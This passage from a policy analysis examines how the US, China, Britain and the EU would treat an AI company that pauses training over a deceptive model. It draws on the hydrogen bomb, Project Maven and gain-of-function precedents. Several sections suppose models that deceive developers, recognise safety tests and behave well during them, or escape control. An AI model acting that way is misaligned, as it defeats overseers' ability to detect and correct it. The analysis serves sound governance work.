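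The tools for such inspections are still at an early stage. IFP recommends a government and industry consortium to develop them, a data center built so that outsiders can fully verify how it is used, and better ways for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's help. IFP also recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Until some form of verification works, officials will find it much easier to support a short pause by one company than a long pause by every company.

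Public opinion could make officials more willing to accept the downsides, as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But people can be concerned about AI without supporting a pause. A 2026 poll by the Associated Press, the research center NORC and the University of Chicago found that 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, according to Cappelletti. Those people might want fewer data centers near their homes and have no opinion about a deceptive model. IFP worries that such a backlash could produce broad bans on data centers, which would slow safety research along with other AI work.

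## What happened in earlier cases when scientists or companies wanted to stop?

In two well-known cases, the US government found willing people to do the work and did not force the unwilling to continue. President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb in 1950 against the advice of his leading atomic scientists. In 2018 the Pentagon turned to other suppliers after staff protests led Google to give up a drone project. In a third case, the government itself paused funding for research that could make viruses more dangerous, from 2014 to 2017.

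None of these cases closely matches an AI company's safety pause. Truman's advisers opposed a faster program but had no project of their own to halt, Google gave up a contract because of how the military might use its product, and many of the virus researchers wanted to carry on.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, so in principle the weapon's power has no limit. American scientists had studied the idea since 1942, mostly at low priority, and called the weapon "the Super."

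In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes other events that had already alarmed Washington, including a communist coup in Eastern Europe, the blockade of Berlin and the communist capture of Peking. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence began campaigning for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, a leading member of Congress's atomic energy committee, warned of "fatal consequences" if the Soviets built it first.

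The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons program, asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. They met in late October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present endorsed such an effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally, because it "might become a weapon of genocide." Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to renounce it only if the Soviet Union did the same. They thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test even without inspections.

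Before Truman decided whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) reported to him that its five commissioners had split three to two against going ahead. It said the Soviets could probably build the bomb about as quickly as the Americans, and that the bomb might not add much to America's power to retaliate by 1956. It also described scientists' support for an all-out program as doubtful unless their leaders supported the policy behind it.

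Two weeks later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the opposite advice. They wrote in *The United States Military Position with Respect to the Development of the Thermonuclear Weapon* (1949) that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. But Galison and Bernstein report in *In Any Light* (1989) that the Pentagon's liaison with the commission admitted that analysts hadn't thought deeply about how to use the bomb.

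Truman gave the question to three officials: the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the Super; Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favored it; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whom Truman trusted most. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer in private, then asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On January 31, 1950, all three recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal did so reluctantly, and Truman approved it in a seven-minute meeting.

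That day, Truman (1950) said in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that he had told the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons." In a poll, the public approved by 73% to 18%, though about half of all respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

Oppenheimer's committee accepted slow work on the Super from 1947 until September 1949. The Soviet test led officials to want a crash program, and the committee objected. Truman was pushed further by the news that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed atomic secrets to the Soviets. In March 1950, weeks after learning this, he secretly ordered preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

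### Finding people to build it

Truman could direct the commission and its laboratories, but he didn't try to draft physicists. In February 1950 Hans Bethe, one of the most respected physicists, told the director of Los Alamos that developing the weapon was morally wrong and unwise, though he might reconsider if war broke out. Richard Feynman later turned down a personal plea from his old teacher, John Wheeler. Los Alamos officials complained that Oppenheimer was staying neutral when a word from him would have brought in recruits.

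According to Galison and Bernstein, Bethe and other holdouts agreed to act as consultants because of the Korean War, which began that June. Bethe still hoped the bomb would prove impossible. Calculations showed that the original design would probably fizzle, and by the end of 1950 nearly all work on it had stopped for technical reasons. Wheeler was frustrated that so few theorists would move to Los Alamos, so he decided to "take the work to the men" and set up a branch of the project at Princeton.

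In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet," and Bethe joined the effort. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, less than three years after Truman's decision. An advisory panel that included Oppenheimer had asked for a delay so that Washington could first propose a ban on such tests, but the panel found no support. Truman himself couldn't get the test postponed a few days until after the presidential election, because the commission's advisers considered a delay too wasteful.

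The government also set up a second weapons laboratory. Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly and lobbied for a competitor. The commission resisted until late 1951, when the Air Force took his side and Lawrence offered a site at Livermore, California. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) records that the laboratory opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a first-year budget of $600,000. Its early designs performed so badly in tests in 1953 and 1954 that observers jeered at them as "fizzles." Los Alamos built the first hydrogen device. So a government that replaces reluctant experts with a new team may have to wait years for results, even with enthusiastic leaders.

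The scientists who opposed the Super kept their freedom but lost influence. Truman didn't reappoint Oppenheimer or two other opponents when their terms ended in 1952. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the bomb was a central issue. Teller testified that the weapon would have arrived about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given it his moral support. If the delay was even half that long, Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm slowed the project more than any formal objection did.

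The Soviet threat was real but less urgent than officials had feared. The Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, 20 months after the United States first tested one that an aircraft could carry. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, later argued that the United States might have missed a chance to prevent the arms race. But nobody in Washington could have known in 1950 how long the American lead would last.

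### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google joined it in September 2017 through the contractor ECS Federal. Google executives described the contract as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. A senior defense official called Maven a "pathfinder" that could lead to further work for Google, according to Fortune (2018).

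Common Dreams (2018) reported that about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Google's executives that began, "Google should not be in the business of war." Several resigned. The employees objected to who would use the software and what for. They didn't claim that it was out of control or that Google had found something wrong with it, so the case resembles Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits in 2026 more than a halt over misalignment.

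Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, first promised that the company would write ethical principles before it took on more work of this kind, but the protests continued. On June 1, 2018, she told staff that Google would let the contract lapse the following March, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Washington Times (2018) quoted her as saying there would be "no follow-on." An email to the petition's signers, which appears in Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), said she had also ruled out similar defense contracts.

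No official is known to have threatened to make Google stay. Google was going to finish its existing contract, so it wasn't breaking its agreement, and the Pentagon had nine months to find a replacement. Other companies wanted the work, and Palantir took over much of it. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. The government expressed its displeasure mainly through criticism. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military.

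The employees' victory didn't last. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons. By May 2026 it had a new Pentagon AI contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, thought Google's employees now had limited leverage. Google's managers wanted the military business and eventually returned to it without a government order. A safety pause could end the same way if it depended on staff pressure and the company's leaders had never agreed with it.

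### The pause on gain-of-function research

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research changes a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do it to develop vaccines and to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, after an outcry, the leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt, which they extended to about a year. No government is known to have pressed them to resume sooner. The US government, which funded both teams, was still deciding under what conditions to fund such experiments.

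The longer pause followed a series of accidents in government laboratories. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. Weeks later, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom outside Washington, and the CDC disclosed that it had accidentally sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. A group of scientists called for a halt to experiments that could create a pandemic virus. Others replied that such research was already safe enough and too useful to stop.

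On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had federal money for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause didn't cover ordinary testing of natural viruses or privately funded research. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

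The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later used that exemption to let ten of them continue, five on flu and five on MERS, according to the New York Times. Some MERS researchers had complained that the pause stopped them from developing infected mice for testing vaccines and treatments.

During the pause, the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits and consulted its biosecurity advisers. It lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, and began reviewing the risks and benefits of each risky project before funding it. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams later got approval to resume. In May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy. His administration therefore doesn't object in principle to halting research it considers dangerous, even though it refuses to organize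 a slowdown in AI.

### What made the difference

| | Hydrogen bomb | Project Maven | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to stop | Most of the government's scientific advisers | Google's staff, then its managers | Some scientists, then the White House |
| Rivalry | The Soviets had just tested an atomic bomb | General concern about China | No country was racing to do it first |
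| Substitutes | Other physicists, though too few at first | Several companies | Safer experiments for some purposes; labs without federal money |
| Government ownership | It owned the laboratories and the weapons | It owned the footage but bought the AI | It paid for the research |
| Kind of danger | Deliberate use | Deliberate use | Mainly accident, with some fear of misuse |
| Outcome | The work sped up | Other suppliers took over | The work paused, with exemptions, then resumed under review |

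The cases suggest that a government is most likely to override its experts when a rival has just advanced. The best evidence comes from within the hydrogen bomb case. The weapon, most of the advisers and the technical doubts were the same at the end of 1949 as they were early in the year, and the biggest change was the Soviet test. The closest equivalent for AI would be a Chinese model overtaking the best American one shortly before an American company paused.

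These cases also suggest that officials would rather replace people than compel them when others will do the work. The Pentagon replaced Google, and in 2026 it turned to Anthropic's competitors. Truman's government took longer, recruiting willing physicists while it waited for events to change the minds of some who were unwilling. Wartime seizures, such as that of Montgomery Ward, are the main exception.

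Government ownership gave officials only limited control. It let Truman restart and enlarge a program without asking a company's permission, but Feynman could still refuse to take part. Officials had the most control over the virus research, where they could stop most of the work by withholding money. Restarting work with funding is much harder, because money may not persuade a researcher who thinks the work is dangerous.

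### Why three cases give no odds

These cases are famous and well documented, so they are a poor sample. Historians would probably never hear of a company that quietly dropped a dangerous project if officials didn't mind, and they might also miss a private threat that worked. Nobody has a list of every time American scientists or companies wanted to stop, so we can't calculate how often the government made them continue.

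The government didn't compel anyone to resume in any of the three cases, but three cases would be too few to estimate how often it does so, even if they had been picked at random. If it compelled resumption 63% of the time, three cases in a row without compulsion would still occur about once in 20 tries. The cases are more useful for showing what officials considered and which options they had.

### How a misaligned model differs

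Nobody in the three cases feared that the product would act against its makers. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb objected to it because they expected it to do what its owners wanted. A general who rejected their moral argument could still want the bomb, but he would have less reason to want an AI model that might deceive him, unless he thought its developer was wrong about the danger.

The virus research is the closest precedent for an AI safety pause, because an accident could cause a disaster during the research itself, before anyone used the results. Officials accepted a long pause in that case, but they had no rival to worry about. Unlike a virus, a deceptive AI model could recognize a safety test and behave well during it, so the company would have trouble proving that the danger was real and, later, that it was gone.

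Nuclear physicists once settled a similar fear by calculation. In 1942 Teller's first rough calculations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite light elements in the earth's crust. By that summer, better calculations indicated that it wouldn't. Nobody can yet calculate whether a particular AI model would escape its developer's control, so officials would have to judge between experts who disagreed.

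A paused AI company would also own the unfinished model the government wanted and employ most of the people who understand it. Oppenheimer's committee could only advise the government, which owned the laboratories and materials and made the decision. Officials would find it harder to go ahead with the company's model than Truman did with the hydrogen bomb. They could, however, turn to a competitor's model, whereas the government had nowhere to buy a hydrogen bomb in 1950.

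## How would China, Britain and the European Union treat a company that paused?

China's government could order a paused AI company to resume, or the whole industry to stop, more easily than the US government could. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which it would choose. Britain has little power over the American company that owns its best-known AI laboratory. The European Union can take a model off its market but has no clear power to make anyone develop one. None of the three is known to have dealt with a frontier developer that paused over misalignment, so the evidence comes from their laws, officials' statements and treatment of companies in other disputes.

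### Beijing's hold over AI companies

The Chinese Communist Party works inside companies as well as through regulators. Its rules call for a party branch in any workplace with at least three party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to let these branches operate. A branch doesn't normally run a private company, but it gives officials a way to hear about a pause and say what they want without a written order.

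The Chinese state also buys small stakes that come with special rights. In 2021 state-backed investors took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the developer of the Doubao chatbot, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The other two can outvote him, but they know that he represents the government that licenses their products.

Two Chinese security laws would help officials compel a company. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, which could cover handing over an existing model. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property and assign military production once it declares a mobilization. A company could hardly resist either law in court, because Chinese judges answer to the Communist Party.

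Chinese officials have already influenced a training run. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading private laboratory, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek followed the advice, but the training kept failing, so it went back to Nvidia chips for that work. The failed attempts delayed the model's release. A month later, the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

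Beijing has also required some top AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval to travel abroad this year, according to 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Chinese-language report based on Bloomberg's. By September, officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives. This isn't a total travel ban, but a Chinese researcher who resigned rather than work on a deceptive model might be unable to join a foreign laboratory, so the threat of resignation would protect a pause less than it does in the United States.

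Foreign ownership gives a company little protection from Beijing either. Beijing made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian report that also draws on Bloomberg. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models and computing clusters. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the proposal would still let foreigners use Chinese models online, but companies would face more oversight when they transferred the underlying technology abroad.

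### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI more readily than Trump does. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can accelerate confidently without working brakes. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In November 2026, he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

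None of these statements is a promise to slow down. When Amodei asked for a slower pace in September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). Amodei's essay had also called for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China, so Guo may have been rejecting the slowdown, the chip limits or both.

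*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. His call matters more than the state press's dismissal of Amodei, because his ministry could lead the investigation if a Chinese company reported a deceptive model.

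The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

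After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement limits how armed forces use AI and would not stop a company from training a model.

The incident channel could matter more to a pause, but the governments haven't explained who will staff it or what happens after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). An AI system breaking into a foreign network would presumably qualify as an incident, but a model that deceived its developers in a laboratory without harming anyone might not. An early warning would be most useful at that stage.

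### Would Beijing order the work to continue or to stop?

China's economic plans are the best reason to expect that its government would order a paused company to resume. In August 2025 the government set a goal of more than 90% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Officials who treat leading AI engineers as strategic assets would dislike seeing a strategic model abandoned, especially if it was the first Chinese model to overtake its American rivals.

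But Chinese officials would seldom need that particular company. Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, and they could give a paused company's chips to another developer. Chips are scarce enough in China to make this attractive. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under license, while they build up a domestic supply. He thinks that supply is many years behind.

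China also has a record of abruptly halting business deals and research. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was to begin. In 2018, after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, the science ministry ordered his team to stop its research, and a court later sent him to prison. Beijing was not racing a rival in either case, so the two cases show how quickly officials can stop work but not whether they would do so if it meant falling behind.

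An industry-wide stop is feasible too, at least for a few days. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, several leading Chinese AI companies simultaneously stopped their chatbots from answering questions about photographs so that students couldn't cheat. The feature was popular, and users knew when it would return.

Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can suspend a public service, but the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. Officials who wanted to end a training run couldn't rely on these rules and would probably just tell the company to stop.

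The Chinese Communist Party's interests make a halt more plausible than the race argument suggests. The party has spent decades making sure no organization in China can act independently of it, and a model that deceives its supervisors threatens that control as well as safety. If the evidence convinced senior leaders, they might stop every similar project and keep the reason secret. If it didn't, the most likely outcome for a company that paused alone would be a quiet investigation while its competitors carried on.

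There is very little public evidence to test this guess against. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including a promise not to develop a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below set thresholds. No Chinese company is known to have announced a pause under such a promise. A pause could have happened without being made public, since a company that found that its model was deceptive might tell only the authorities.

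### Britain and Google DeepMind

In April 2025 Britain ordered a foreign-owned company to keep working. The Chinese owner of British Steel was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country that could make steel from iron ore. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day, and the furnaces stayed lit. The Act lets ministers direct a steel company to keep its equipment running, and take control of the equipment if the company doesn't comply.

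This is a closer precedent for forcing a company to resume work than anything the US government has done to an AI company, and a democracy created the power in one day. But the law covers only steel, so ministers would need a new law for AI. The steelworkers also wanted to keep working, whereas the researchers at a paused laboratory might have asked for the pause.

Existing British law gives ministers less power to make a company resume. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations, including rules for requisitioning property, if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can't ban strikes, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers renew them. No government has used these powers. A pause wouldn't normally count as such an emergency, but a cyberattack might if only the paused model could help to stop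 it.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block takeovers or set conditions on them, but it doesn't cover deals completed before November 2020, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. The act can also cover transfers of assets such as code, so ministers might be able to stop Google from moving an unfinished model out of a British subsidiary. That would keep the files in Britain but wouldn't make anyone work on them.

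As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, DeepMind was founded in London but its most capable models are American products, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns it. Managers in California could continue a training run that the London staff wanted to stop, or stop one that British ministers wanted to continue. If ministers seized the model files, they couldn't do much with them, because Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

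Britain would mainly contribute evidence. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, usually by agreement with their developers, but can't order a company to stop or resume. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers also found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

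Tests like these could help a company that had found signs of deception. If British testers, who already work with CAISI, confirmed the finding, officials in Washington would have more trouble dismissing it as a publicity stunt. They could also undermine a pause if they failed to reproduce the result.

### What the European Union could order

If the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that a model poses a serious risk, the EU's AI Act lets it ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

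These powers mostly apply to models on the market, and the act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Developers of the largest models must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the act's threshold for computing power. The Commission might know about a training run before the company paused it, but it could do little about a model that nobody in Europe was using.

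The European Commission would find it awkward to object to a pause. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks developers must assess. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed, so each could describe a pause as keeping that promise.

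No EU law clearly allows an order to resume. The closest are two laws for supply crises. The European Chips Act lets the Commission require certain chip factories to put crisis orders first, but it covers semiconductors, not AI models. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which began to apply in May 2026, lets the Commission ask companies to give priority to goods needed in an emergency. A company can decline if it gives its reasons, and concern that its model may be deceiving it would be a good reason.

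National governments have stronger powers than the EU because its treaties leave national security to them. France has one of the broadest laws. Since 2023, its defense code has let the cabinet requisition any person, company, property or service needed to counter a threat to the life of the nation. On paper, this law goes further than the US Defense Production Act, which doesn't cover employment contracts. The French government could try to use it on Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, but French courts would still have to decide whether the work was necessary and proportionate.

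But an order to Mistral would have little effect on frontier AI development worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China. European governments could press an American company's local staff to keep working, but the models and most of the chips would still be in America, and the company would still decide there whether to resume.

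The EU could still affect a dispute in Washington. If the US government forced a company to finish and release a model that the company had called deceptive, the Commission could keep the model off the European market. The company would then have to weigh lost European sales against American penalties. The Pentagon would care much less, since it doesn't need European permission to use a model.

### Allies that depend on American models

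Most allies would have no reason to oppose a pause on an unreleased model. They would lose something only if a company withdrew a model they were already using, as happened in June 2026. The order to Anthropic initially contained no exception for allies, and the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Allied cybersecurity agencies would probably press hardest for a withdrawn model to return. In their paper on national control of frontier AI, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that attackers keep nearly the best capabilities even when legitimate users lose access, because attackers can run open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts. Withdrawing a model would therefore hurt defenders but might make little difference to attackers. This argument is weaker if the withdrawn model is deceptive, since installing it to defend a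 power company's network could let in another intruder.

Woodward and Rogoyski find that allied countries have some leverage through the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip manufacturing. American AI companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreign users hurts them. But the June order went ahead despite that revenue, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments can override commercial preferences. They recommend that dependent countries negotiate together for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation.

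Proposals to protect allies from governments cutting off access to AI models could cause trouble if a company withdrew a model for safety. A contract that guaranteed continued service would protect a hospital from a sudden export order, but it would also let a customer demand that the developer keep running a model it no longer trusted. Allies could avoid this by accepting a safety exception in the contract and keeping an older or open-weight model ready as a replacement.

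Allies could use the same supply chain to help maintain a pause. Belfield proposes barring countries without certified AI safeguards from importing the most advanced chips. He notes that many steps in making these chips can be done by only one to three companies worldwide, fewer than make most sensitive nuclear equipment. But a Dutch or Taiwanese threat to withhold supplies would affect next year's data centers more than this year's training run, and neither government would lightly threaten the country it relies on for defense.

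### Why each government's expectations matter

Beijing's response to an American pause would depend on how long it expected the pause to last. Suppose Washington stops all frontier training and asks China to do the same, and Beijing thinks there is a chance *c* that Washington will cancel. Say that joining a pause that holds is worth 1 point more to China than continuing alone, because it reduces a shared danger. If Washington cancels, having joined leaves China 3 points worse off than if it had kept working. Joining then makes sense only if

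(1 − *c*) × 1 > *c* × 3,

which means *c* must be below 25%. These numbers are invented, but the threshold falls as being left behind becomes more costly. If Beijing would rather use an American pause to get ahead, the first number is negative and no promise from Washington would persuade it to join.

American officials have given Beijing reasons to put *c* well above 25%. Garekar reports that in September Trump said of America's lead over China, "frankly I want to keep it that way." On November 20, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American labs had to maintain their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who had followed the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic could also doubt that a company's own decision to stop would last once the military needed its model.

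If one American company paused alone, Beijing would have even less reason to respond, because the company's competitors would still be working. Sacks and Kratsios can let one company pause without making a national pause any more believable.

Washington has a similar problem with Beijing. Chinese leaders could stop their industry with a few phone calls and restart it just as easily, without anyone abroad finding out. An American reversal would probably become public through a lawsuit, a leak or a resignation. A Chinese promise would therefore need more inspection to be as believable as an American one. American officials who expect China to cheat will also be quicker to override a pause at home, which would confirm Beijing's doubts about American promises.

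A law that prevented the president from cancelling a pause without anyone else's approval would lower *c*, as would independent monitoring of data centers in both countries. Washington could also try to make trust matter less by using the incident channel to describe how a company had caught its model deceiving people. Chinese laboratories could then run the same tests on their own models. If they found deception too, Beijing would have a reason to stop even if it expected the Americans to resume.
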